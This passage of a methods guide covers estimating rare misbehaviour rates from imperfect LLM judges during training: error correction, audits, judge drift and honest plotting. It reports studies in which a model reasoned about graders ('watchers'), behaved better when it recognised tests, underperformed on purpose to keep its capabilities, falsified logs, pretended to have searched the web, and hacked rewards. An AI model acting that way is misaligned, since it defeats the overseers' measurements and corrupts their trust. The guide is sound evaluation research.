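If the true rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%, 50 of 10,000 rollouts contain misbehaviour. A judge that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean rollouts will flag 45 of the 50, plus about 100 of the 9,950 clean ones. The reported rate is then about 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, and only about 31% of the flags are correct.

More rollouts don't reduce the error in the flagged rate. This error also makes relative increases look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the flagged rate rises only from 1.4% to 1.9%.

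*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in the example reports the correct rate on average when the true rate is 9.1%, because its misses and false flags cancel out. A developer who checked the reported rate at a checkpoint with about that much misbehaviour would find it almost exactly right, and could wrongly expect the same accuracy when the true rate is 0.5%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case, in which a model judge checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. Its 8 false positives partly offset its 16 misses, so the overall rate shifted by only 4 percentage points.

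### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged rate $g$ is made up of correct flags and false ones:

$$g = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $s-f$ gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{g-f}{s-f}$$

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. In the example it gives $(1.445\%-1\%)/(90\%-1\%)=0.5\%$. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails if $s=f$. The judge is then equally likely to flag misbehaving and clean rollouts, so its flags contain no information about the rate.

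The evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from rollouts that people have labelled. If there are $m_1$ labelled cases and $m_0$ labelled clean rollouts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{g(1-g)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

This is the formula that Lee and colleagues use, in the notation of the example. When $p$ is small, $p^2$ makes the last term negligible, while $(1-p)^2$ is almost 1. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate therefore passes into the result almost undiminished. With 200 judged rollouts, 200 labelled clean rollouts and 50 labelled cases, the contributions are:

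| Source of uncertainty | Standard error it adds to the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| The 200 judged rollouts | 0.95 points |
| The false-positive rate | 0.79 points |
| The sensitivity | 0.02 points |
| All three combined | 1.23 points |

The combined error is more than twice the 0.5% rate. Even with a million judged rollouts, the standard error would stay at about 0.79 points. Bringing the false-positive rate's contribution down to 0.1 points would take about 12,400 labelled clean rollouts.

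Even if the judge made no mistakes on the labelled set, it isn't safe to set $f$ to zero. By the rule of three, 200 clean rollouts without a false flag are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. Lee and colleagues avoid a zero by adding two imaginary verdicts, one correct and one wrong. With 200 labels this sets $f$ to about 0.5%, the same as the true rate in the example. The adjustment is sensible for common outcomes, but it can determine the estimate when the outcome is rare.

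### Why a corrected rate can be negative

The correction subtracts the average number of false flags, but the actual number varies from sample to sample. If a sample contains fewer than average, the correction subtracts too much. In the example, a test of 200 rollouts gives a negative estimate about 21% of the time, even if the evaluator knows $s$ and $f$ exactly.

Poor estimates of the error rates make this worse. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because the judge's specificity there was estimated from three human labels. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, which discusses COVID-19 surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) also object that the correction often gives negative rates and that analysts treat the error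 rates as known.

A common fix is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this, and also carries the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy into the final interval by repeatedly drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity. Replacing negatives is harmless for a single estimate, but it biases the average across many checkpoints upwards because it removes only the errors on the low side. With 200 rollouts per test, the average estimate is 0.65% when the true rate is 0.5%, and 0.3% when the policy never misbehaves. To estimate a trend, it is therefore better to fit the original counts and include the judge's errors in the model.

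In the five-checkpoint example, assuming a false-positive rate of 1% gives corrected rates of −1.1% at the three checkpoints without flags, −0.6% at step 500 and 2.2% at step 1,000. Four negative rates suggest that 1% is too high, though one alone could easily be noise. A judge that flagged 1% of clean rollouts would have only about a 0.3% chance of flagging at most one of the first 800. The flagged rate therefore puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which is useful when misbehaviour is rare.

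### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

A low flagged rate also means a person can usually read every flagged rollout. If the reviewers classify them correctly, this removes the false positives. It doesn't recover the cases the judge missed, so in the example the confirmed rate is 0.45%, and it would be 0.25% if the judge caught only half the cases.

To estimate the misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of *unflagged* rollouts as well. If the judge flags $F$ of $n$ rollouts and the reviewers confirm $C$ of them, then find $M$ cases among $a$ unflagged ones, the estimate is

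$$\hat p=\frac{C}{n}+\left(1-\frac{F}{n}\right)\frac{M}{a}$$

This needs no separate values for $s$ and $f$, but missed cases are even rarer than the behaviour. In the example, about one unflagged rollout in 2,000 is a missed case, so an audit of 200 has a 90% chance of finding none. It then bounds the missed cases at 1.5% of unflagged rollouts, three times the true rate.

The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the labels towards the judge's verdict. Mixing flagged and unflagged rollouts, and hiding the training step too, keeps reviewers from being more suspicious of late checkpoints than early ones.

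### What agreement with people can hide

Researchers often justify a model judge by reporting how well it agrees with people, then run ordinary statistics on its verdicts. Arawjo tested this practice in simulations for evalstats. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement for yes-or-no verdicts, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At a kappa of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", tests that should have given false alarms 5% of the time could give them about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, the risk of false alarms was highest at scores of 0.80 to 0.90 on most agreement measures.

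A judge can agree closely with human ratings and still produce a false finding, because its errors may fall mostly on one side of a comparison. Arawjo gives an example with synthetic data, where the judge favours long answers. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.83, but its scores showed no difference between a wordy system and a plainer one. After correction, the plainer system was ahead by 1.43 points out of 25. If a policy's answers grow longer during training, the same bias could create or conceal a trend.

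Agreement is also a poor guide to the judge's quality when the behaviour is rare. The judge in the example agrees with the truth on 99% of rollouts, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.5%. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the example judge has a kappa of 0.89 on a test set in which half the rollouts misbehave, but 0.46 when the true rate is 0.5%.

Arawjo recommends correcting the results however high the agreement is, using *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random subset of the rollouts, and the estimate is

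$$\hat p=\bar y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar v_{\text{all}}-\bar v_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where $\bar y$ is the rate according to people and $\bar v$ the rate according to the judge. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 if the judge adds no information. The estimate can then rely on the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable with a poor judge.

Arawjo advises at least 15 human labels per condition, and preferably 30, but warns that 100% agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". Even 30 is far too few here. At a true rate of 0.5%, 30 random rollouts contain no cases 86% of the time, and a judge that never flagged anything would then appear perfect.

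The judge's verdicts also add less precision than one might hope, because the gain depends on their squared correlation with the human labels. That is 0.28 in the example, and Arawjo suggests it should be at least 0.4. If the judge scores 10,000 rollouts and humans label a random 1,000 of them, the standard error would be about 0.19 percentage points. Reviewing all of the roughly 145 flagged rollouts and 855 random unflagged ones takes the same human effort and reduces the standard error to about 0.10 points. However, about 65% of such audits would find no missed case, so the evaluator would still need to report an upper bound on the misses.

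Sensitivity is hard to measure for a related reason. Anglin points out that the relevant sample size for estimating it is the number of real cases among the labelled texts. At a true rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 labelled rollouts contains about ten real cases. If the judge catches nine of ten, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

### When the judge's accuracy changes during training

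A judge's accuracy depends on the outputs it grades, and reinforcement learning changes those outputs. The judge's error rates can therefore change between checkpoints, and the flagged rate may not follow the direction of the true rate as it would if the error rates were constant. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 1.4% of outputs. If only the false-positive rate changed, rising to 3%, the flagged rate would climb to 3.4%. If instead the true rate tripled to 1.5% while sensitivity fell to 30%, the flagged rate would stay at 1.4%.

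*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy can differ between the models it grades. Two model judges graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but according to the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's value of $s-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma as more accurate but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

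Two checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the problem may often be smaller. However, a policy's language can change in ways that affect a judge. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in a model's reasoning during training, and how the model increasingly used them to refer to whoever might be grading or monitoring it. Noticing this took extensive manual review. A judge that people had checked only on early checkpoints could easily have missed it.

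Some training methods already allow for this kind of drift. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a program that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based grader and keeps updating its estimate of how often the grader wrongly rejects answers.

The judge may also change while the policy stays the same, for example when a company updates the model behind it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples and having the judge rescore some of them from time to time. Since the examples never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. But the fixed set can't show new behaviour by the policy, which appears only in new rollouts.

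The evaluator should therefore save all rollouts and rescore every checkpoint with one fixed version of the judge, which removes differences caused by updates to the judge. People then need to label rollouts from both early and late checkpoints and compare the judge's error rates on the two sets. In the five-checkpoint example, the quickest useful check is to read the six flagged rollouts from step 1,000. If all six are false positives, the apparent rise came from the judge. If all six are real, the judge may still have missed cases earlier in the run.

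Repeated checks of a judge don't always find a problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) warns that a judge "will not stay aligned", and describes weekly human reviews of about 300 items drawn from accepted and rejected outputs. But in every weekly sample during a large online trial, the judge's agreement with the majority stayed within the normal range for individual human raters. No policy was being trained with reinforcement learning in that trial, so it is weak evidence about drift during a training run.

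### When the policy reasons about being tested

Even a perfect judge measures behaviour only on the test prompts. If the policy behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the measured rate can change without any change in how the policy behaves in ordinary use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied *metagaming* over part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They use the term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A narrower form is *evaluation awareness*, in which the model's reasoning includes a statement that it is in a test of its alignment. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, although the training contained no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase,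 because in one scenario metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Suppose a policy misbehaves in 3% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If the share it recognises as tests rises from 2% to 60%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 2.9% to 1.2%, but the rate in real use, where almost nothing is a test, stays close to 3%.

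Metagaming doesn't always accompany better behaviour, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the measured rate. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of that training stage to 0.7% in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether safety training had made the model behave well for the right reasons or had taught it to stop writing its metagaming down. In another scenario, where the model would lose capabilities if it did well on a test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

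A falling test rate is evidence of better behaviour on those tests, but not necessarily elsewhere. Splitting the rollouts by whether the reasoning mentions a test helps only partly, because a policy may recognise a test without mentioning it. It is more informative to change the cues or incentives in the scenario and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Measuring on realistic and real traffic

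Metagaming is much rarer outside tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that monitors flagged it, and people confirmed it, in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because one is per conversation and the other is per turn. Both leave out whatever the monitors missed, since people reviewed only the flags.

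In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.2 misbehaved in tests and in real use. They also tried *deployment simulation*, which takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a new one.

| Source of samples | Evaluation awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
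| Real ChatGPT traffic | 0.018% of 299,000 | 0.12% of 300,000 |
| Deployment simulation | 0.007% of 300,000 | 0.076% of 224,000 |
| Tests for scheming | 26.80% of 10,000 | 61.87% of 10,000 |

These are the rates at which model judges flagged behaviour, not corrected for the judges' errors. At such low rates, false positives could account for many of the flags in real traffic. But false positives can't explain the gap of more than two orders of magnitude between real traffic and the tests for scheming, unless the judges' accuracy differs enormously between the two.

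Realistic prompts also helped Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between successive models. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But across the 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions of the exact rate were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue.

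The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. So a realistic prompt is not enough if the rest of the setting is artificial.

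The researchers used the same judge instructions to make the forecast and to check it, so that a change in the instructions couldn't be mistaken for a change in behaviour. When the judges had changed between published reports, the researchers recalculated the older GPT-5 results to make them comparable.

Realistic tests need large samples. At 35 cases per 100,000, a test of 200 replies has only a 7% chance of containing one, and a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise far more false flags than true ones. Deployment simulation therefore needs tens of thousands of replies and a far more specific judge. Even that is not enough for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

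Tests built to provoke failures are still necessary for finding such cases. But they measure how often a model fails on the provoking prompts, and estimating the rate in ordinary use from that requires knowing how often such situations arise. Williams and colleagues compared released models, but a developer could replay the same conversations through several checkpoints of one run. If misbehaviour fell sharply on the tests but stayed level on the replayed conversations, and there were enough replies to detect a similar fall, the developer would have good reason to doubt that the policy had improved in ordinary use.

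## Reporting and plotting measured points apart from trends

A plot of misbehaviour against training step usually combines measurements with guesses about the steps in between. If a single solid line shows both, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator tested five checkpoints or a thousand. A few drawing conventions prevent this.

### What each part of a plot means

In the table, *established* conventions are common in careful machine learning papers, and *borrowed* ones are standard in another field. *Suggested* ones are not yet common, and the argument for them is that they would prevent errors.

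| Part of the plot | Meaning | Convention | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | An evaluator tested the checkpoint saved at this step | Draw markers only at tested steps | Suggested |
| Label such as 6/200 | Flagged and tested rollouts | Print it beside each marker | Borrowed from medical trials |
| Vertical bar | Rates compatible with the count | State the method and confidence level | Established |
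| Downward arrow | The judge flagged nothing | Start the arrow at the upper limit | Borrowed from physics |
| Segment between markers | None, except to guide the eye | Make it dashed or faint | Suggested |
| Fitted curve with a band | Rates that follow if the model is right | Name the model and the fitted data in the caption | Suggested |
| Curve beyond the last tested step | A forecast | Change the line style where the data end | Suggested |
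| Shaded band across runs | Depends on the calculation | State what varies: rollouts, prompts or runs | Established |

Connecting segments are useful in a plot with several runs because they show which markers belong to the same run. The segments should be straight, since a smooth curve through the points can show impossible rates. In the five-checkpoint example, a natural cubic spline (a common choice) gives a rate of −0.1% at step 125.

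Forecasts need a different line style because they depend heavily on which model is fitted. By step 1,500, for example, the logistic fit on the training step predicts a rate three times as high as the fit on the logarithm of the step. The data stop at step 1,000, and a solid curve that continued past that point would hide this.

### One example drawn four ways

The table shows the heights a reader would see in four plots of the same 1,000 rollouts. The raw points have Clopper-Pearson intervals.

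| Step | Raw point (95% interval) | Joined points | Logistic fit (95% band) | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (0% to 1.8%) | 0% | 0.007% (0% to 0.7%) | 0% |
| 250 | 0% (0% to 1.8%) | 0% | 0.03% (0% to 0.9%) | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% (0.01% to 2.8%) | 0.5% | 0.14% (0.01% to 1.3%) | 0.2% |
| 750 | 0% (0% to 1.8%) | 0% | 0.6% (0.2% to 1.9%) | 0.1% |
| 875 | none | 1.5% | 1.3% (0.6% to 2.8%) | 0.7% |
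| 1,000 | 3% (1.1% to 6.4%) | 3% | 2.7% (1.2% to 6.0%) | 1.3% |

The raw points appear as five separate markers with tall, overlapping bars. A reader would see little more than a probable rise at the end of the run. Joining the points adds a small bump at step 500, a recovery and a steep climb, a pattern the counts can't support. The logistic curve rises smoothly, with no bump, and passes above the marker at step 750, where the judge flagged nothing.

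Exponential smoothing changes the picture most at the end. Dashboards for following training runs often offer it as a way to make noisy curves easier to read. Each smoothed value $s_i$ is a weighted average of the previous smoothed value and the new measurement $x_i$. With a weight of 0.6 on the previous value,

$$s_i = 0.6\,s_{i-1} + 0.4\,x_i$$

The smoothed value is 0.2% at step 500 and 0.12% at step 750. At step 1,000 it is

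$$0.6\times0.12\% + 0.4\times3\% \approx 1.3\%$$

The evaluator measured 3% at what is probably the most important checkpoint, but the smoothed curve shows less than half of that. Some programs correct for the small number of values at the start, which raises the result only to 1.4%. If the evaluator also measured 3% at every later checkpoint, the smoothed curve would need four more checkpoints, or 1,000 steps, to get above 2.7%.

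Smoothing is much less harmful in a log with a value for every training step. When a rate climbs steadily, a curve with this weight trails it by 1.5 measurements, which is 1.5 steps in such a log but 375 steps in the example. Smoothing also halves the standard error when the rate is constant. With 256 rollouts per step, the default in the runs that Deng and colleagues recorded, the standard error at a rate of 0.5% would fall from 0.44 to 0.22 percentage points.

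Wang and colleagues avoid most of the delay with a centred moving average, which averages each step with the two before it and the two after it. They shorten the window at the ends of a run. When they plot the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut, they leave out steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers, because a percentage of so few would be unstable. A centred average can start to rise up to two steps before a sudden jump, but that hardly matters for onsets with ranges of 4 to 142 steps. Anyone who smooths a curve should state the method and the weight or window, and draw the raw values faintly behind it.

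### Zero counts on a logarithmic axis

Misbehaviour rates can span several orders of magnitude. In one run, the exploit rate EleutherAI measured rose from 0.029% to 61%. A logarithmic axis makes both ends of that range visible, but it cannot show zero.

In the five-checkpoint example, a plotting program might drop the three checkpoints with no flagged rollouts and join the other two. The line from 0.5% at step 500 to 3% at step 1,000 would pass through 1.2% at step 750, where the evaluator had tested 200 rollouts and flagged none.

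Physicists and astronomers plot a search that found nothing as an *upper limit*, a short horizontal line at the highest value compatible with the data, with an arrow pointing down from it. For 0 misbehaviors in 200 samples, the line goes at 1.8% if the evaluator uses the same two-sided 95% intervals as for the other points, or at 1.5% with the one-sided bound from the rule of three. The evaluator should state in the caption which bound the line shows.

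Readers can easily mistake these arrows for measurements. The arrow at step 750 would start above the marker at step 500, even though the evaluator found fewer cases at step 750. An arrow also starts lower when the test is larger. With 200 clean rollouts at one checkpoint and 1,000 at the next, the one-sided limits are 1.5% and 0.3%. The only known difference is the size of the test, but a reader could mistake the lower limit for a fivefold improvement. Labeling the arrows 0/200 and 0/1,000 shows that the test sizes differ.

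Replacing zero with a small number is worse, because the plot then shows a marker at a rate that nobody measured. Adding half a case to each count has the same problem. It puts a test with no misbehavior in 200 rollouts at 0.25%, and one with none in 2,000 at 0.025%. Deng and colleagues have a good reason to replace zero inside their simulator, where a starting probability of zero would make the log-odds infinite. Even there, the choice of number matters, because using one in 10,000 instead of one in a million raises the starting log-odds by 4.6. If the rates don't span orders of magnitude, a linear axis can show the zeros as measured. An axis from 0 to 7% is enough for the five-checkpoint example.

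### What a shaded band covers

Suppose a developer trains a model five times with the same recipe and tests 200 rollouts at the end of each run. The judge flags 0, 0, 2, 8 and 20 of them, so the average rate is 3%. The developer could draw any of these ranges as a shaded band around the average:

| Band | Range |
|---|---|
| 95% interval for the 1,000 rollouts, ignoring differences between runs | 2.0% to 4.3% |
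| Mean plus or minus one standard error across runs | 1.1% to 4.9% |
| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation across runs | −1.2% to 7.2% |
| 95% interval for the mean across runs | −2.3% to 8.3% |
| Lowest run to highest run | 0% to 10% |

The widest band is more than four times as wide as the narrowest. Without a caption, a reader could take the narrowest band to mean that another run would probably end between 2.0% and 4.3%, although only one of the five runs ended in that range, at 4%.

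In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues urged reinforcement learning researchers to repeat their experiments more often and report confidence intervals. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that 3 to 10 runs were still typical and that most papers compared average or median scores without any interval. They trained five game-playing algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the median score varied. Some published medians were far above or below what the algorithm would achieve on average.

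Agarwal and colleagues recommend intervals for all such results and ask researchers to publish the score of every run. Their captions are good examples. One identifies the shading as "pointwise" 95% confidence bands and names the method that produced them. Pointwise means the 95% applies separately at each position on the horizontal axis, so the chance that the band contains the whole true curve can be much lower. Another caption gives the number of runs per game and lists the two algorithms that had a different number.

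A correct interval for the average still doesn't show how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard error shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs, while the spread between runs does not. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions passed a normality test. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The average curve fell between the successes and the failures and matched no individual run, and a band of one standard deviation did not include the failures.

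Tanaka and Mahmood propose drawing every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. They also group neighbouring values into bins to make the curves readable, and say so in the caption. Estimating extreme percentiles takes many runs, which they acknowledge makes the method less applicable to large language models. But drawing every run is possible with any number. If a developer has three runs and a hack spreads through only one, three separate curves would show that, while an average would show the hack spreading to a third of the rollouts.

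### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results

Reporting a checkpoint because its measured rate was unusually high or low gives a misleading estimate, even with a complete caption. Suppose the true rate is 1% at all five checkpoints, and the evaluator tests 200 rollouts at each. The judge then flags two per checkpoint on average. But the highest of the five counts averages 3.7, a rate of 1.9%, which is almost twice the true rate. The lowest averages 0.6, or 0.3%, which is about 70% too low. With 20 checkpoints, the highest observed rate averages 2.5%.

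An ordinary confidence interval around the chosen count doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if the evaluator would have reported that checkpoint whatever its result. The simplest remedy is to sample new rollouts from the chosen checkpoint and report only those, as in a search for the onset. Alternatively, the evaluator can set a rule beforehand, such as always reporting the final checkpoint.

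This kind of selection has distorted comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues describe how some papers reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. One algorithm, CURL, had been scored by a method similar to taking the maximum. The published results had suggested that CURL was better than a rival algorithm, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same method, its scores were far above those published for CURL.

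Golechha and colleagues evaluated misalignment at every checkpoint of one run. For each of their other runs, they picked one checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked. This is less risky than picking the checkpoint with the most misalignment, because they measured misalignment with separate tests. If they didn't use those results to choose the checkpoint, chance errors in the results would not have affected the choice. Picking a checkpoint just after the peak also suits their question, which was whether a model that has learned to hack also misbehaves elsewhere.

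Golechha and colleagues disclose their choice of checkpoints, so readers know that the published rates describe models near their peak of hacking. The final models and the average checkpoint could have different rates. The fully evaluated run shows how much misalignment changed over time during that run. They also published the checkpoints with their step numbers, so others can test whether a different choice would have changed the result.

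### What recent captions disclose

Papers from 2026 vary a lot in how much their captions explain. The table covers only what the captions themselves contain.

| Figure | In the caption | Not in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues: hacking during training | Solid lines show hacking rates and dotted lines a text-matching proxy for reasoning that mentions hacking | Rollouts per step, intervals, any smoothing |
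| Golechha and colleagues: bar charts of misalignment | Error bars are 95% confidence intervals | Answers per bar, choice of checkpoint |
| Wang and colleagues: six hacks during training | A dashed vertical line marks onset | Outputs per step, any smoothing, range of possible onsets |
| Deng and colleagues: hacking in real and simulated runs | Each panel compares real runs with simulations | Number of runs of each kind |
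| *MiMo-V2.6*: hacking during training | The curve shows *detected* hacks in the final run | Rollouts per step, how a hack counts as detected |
| *MiMo-V2.6*: coding scores with several agent programs | Light lines show individual programs and a thick line their mean | Number of tasks, intervals |

Much of the missing information is available elsewhere. Deng and colleagues explain in their appendix that they compared 100 simulations of each recipe with ten real runs in the main evaluation, and with five real runs for one of the plotted examples. Xiaomi's team has put the log of its training run online. But people often copy a figure into a presentation or post without the rest of the paper, so the caption should contain whatever a reader needs to avoid a serious mistake.

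Xiaomi's hacking curve has too little sampling error to need an interval, but the word "detected" is essential because the grader can miss hacks. In the figure by Wang and colleagues, a single dashed line works for the hack with an onset range of 4 steps, but it looks too exact for the one with a range of 142 steps. A shaded strip from step 301 to step 443 would mark that onset better.

Error bars on the bar charts in the post by Golechha and colleagues helped keep small differences from looking more meaningful than they were. In the comments, a reader was unsure how much to conclude from an experiment with *inoculation prompting*, which changes what the training prompt says about hacking so that learning to hack does less harm elsewhere. A co-author agreed that the low rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to say much.

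The captions also show that line styles vary in meaning between papers. Dashed or dotted lines mark a proxy measure in one paper and an onset in another, and Deng and colleagues use a dashed line for perfect agreement between simulation and reality. A dashed segment between two checkpoints therefore also needs an explanation.

Runs in which a behaviour never becomes common need their own symbol in a plot of onsets. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such a run to its last step in their calculations, which makes the average depend on the length of training. Suppose three runs reach onset at steps 120, 150 and 180, and two have not reached it when training ends at step 300. The average onset is 210. If training had ended at step 400 and the two runs had still not reached onset, the average would be 250. The median, which Deng and colleagues use for their main measure, is 180 in both cases,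 but it also depends on the length of training if more than half the runs never reach onset. Medical researchers label patients as *censored* if they have not had the event when a study ends. An evaluator could do the same for runs by drawing an arrow to the right from the last step. Wang and colleagues do something similar when a detector raises no alarm in a trial, recording a miss instead of assigning a step.

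### A minimal report

A short table can hold most of what a reader needs to check a result or fit a different trend. For language model evaluations in general, Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, as other sciences do. If the questions come in groups, he adds a column for the number of groups. To compare two models, he reports the difference, its interval and the correlation between their scores. For rare behaviour, the table should give the count and an exact interval instead of the standard error, which is zero when the judge flags nothing.

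The sampling temperature also belongs in the table. Miller warns against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In one of his examples, setting it to zero triples that variation.

| What to report | Entry for the five-checkpoint example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and judge | The stated behaviour, as flagged by one version of the judge; no correction for its errors |
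| Prompts | 200 at each checkpoint, newly drawn at random from one stated distribution |
| Rollouts | One per prompt, at the stated temperature |
| Checkpoints | Steps 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000; every checkpoint that the developer saved |
| Flagged/tested | 0/200, 0/200, 1/200, 0/200, 6/200 |
| Intervals | Two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson, separately for each checkpoint |
| Training runs | One |
| Trend | Logistic regression on the training step, fitted to all five counts |
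| Smoothing | None |

A caption for the corresponding plot, on a logarithmic axis, could read:

> **Flagged rollouts at five checkpoints of one training run.** Markers show the checkpoints with at least one flagged rollout, and labels give flagged/tested rollouts. Bars are two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. They account for the random choice of prompts and rollouts, but not for the judge's errors or differences between training runs. Where the judge flagged nothing, an arrow points down from the upper limit of the same interval (1.8%). Dashed grey segments join the markers, or the upper limit where there is an arrow, and only guide the eye. The solid curve is a logistic regression on the training step, fitted to all five counts. Its shaded 95% band is pointwise and calculated assuming the rate follows this type of curve. The dotted part after step 1,000 is a forecast. The evaluator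 tested every saved checkpoint and did not smooth the data.
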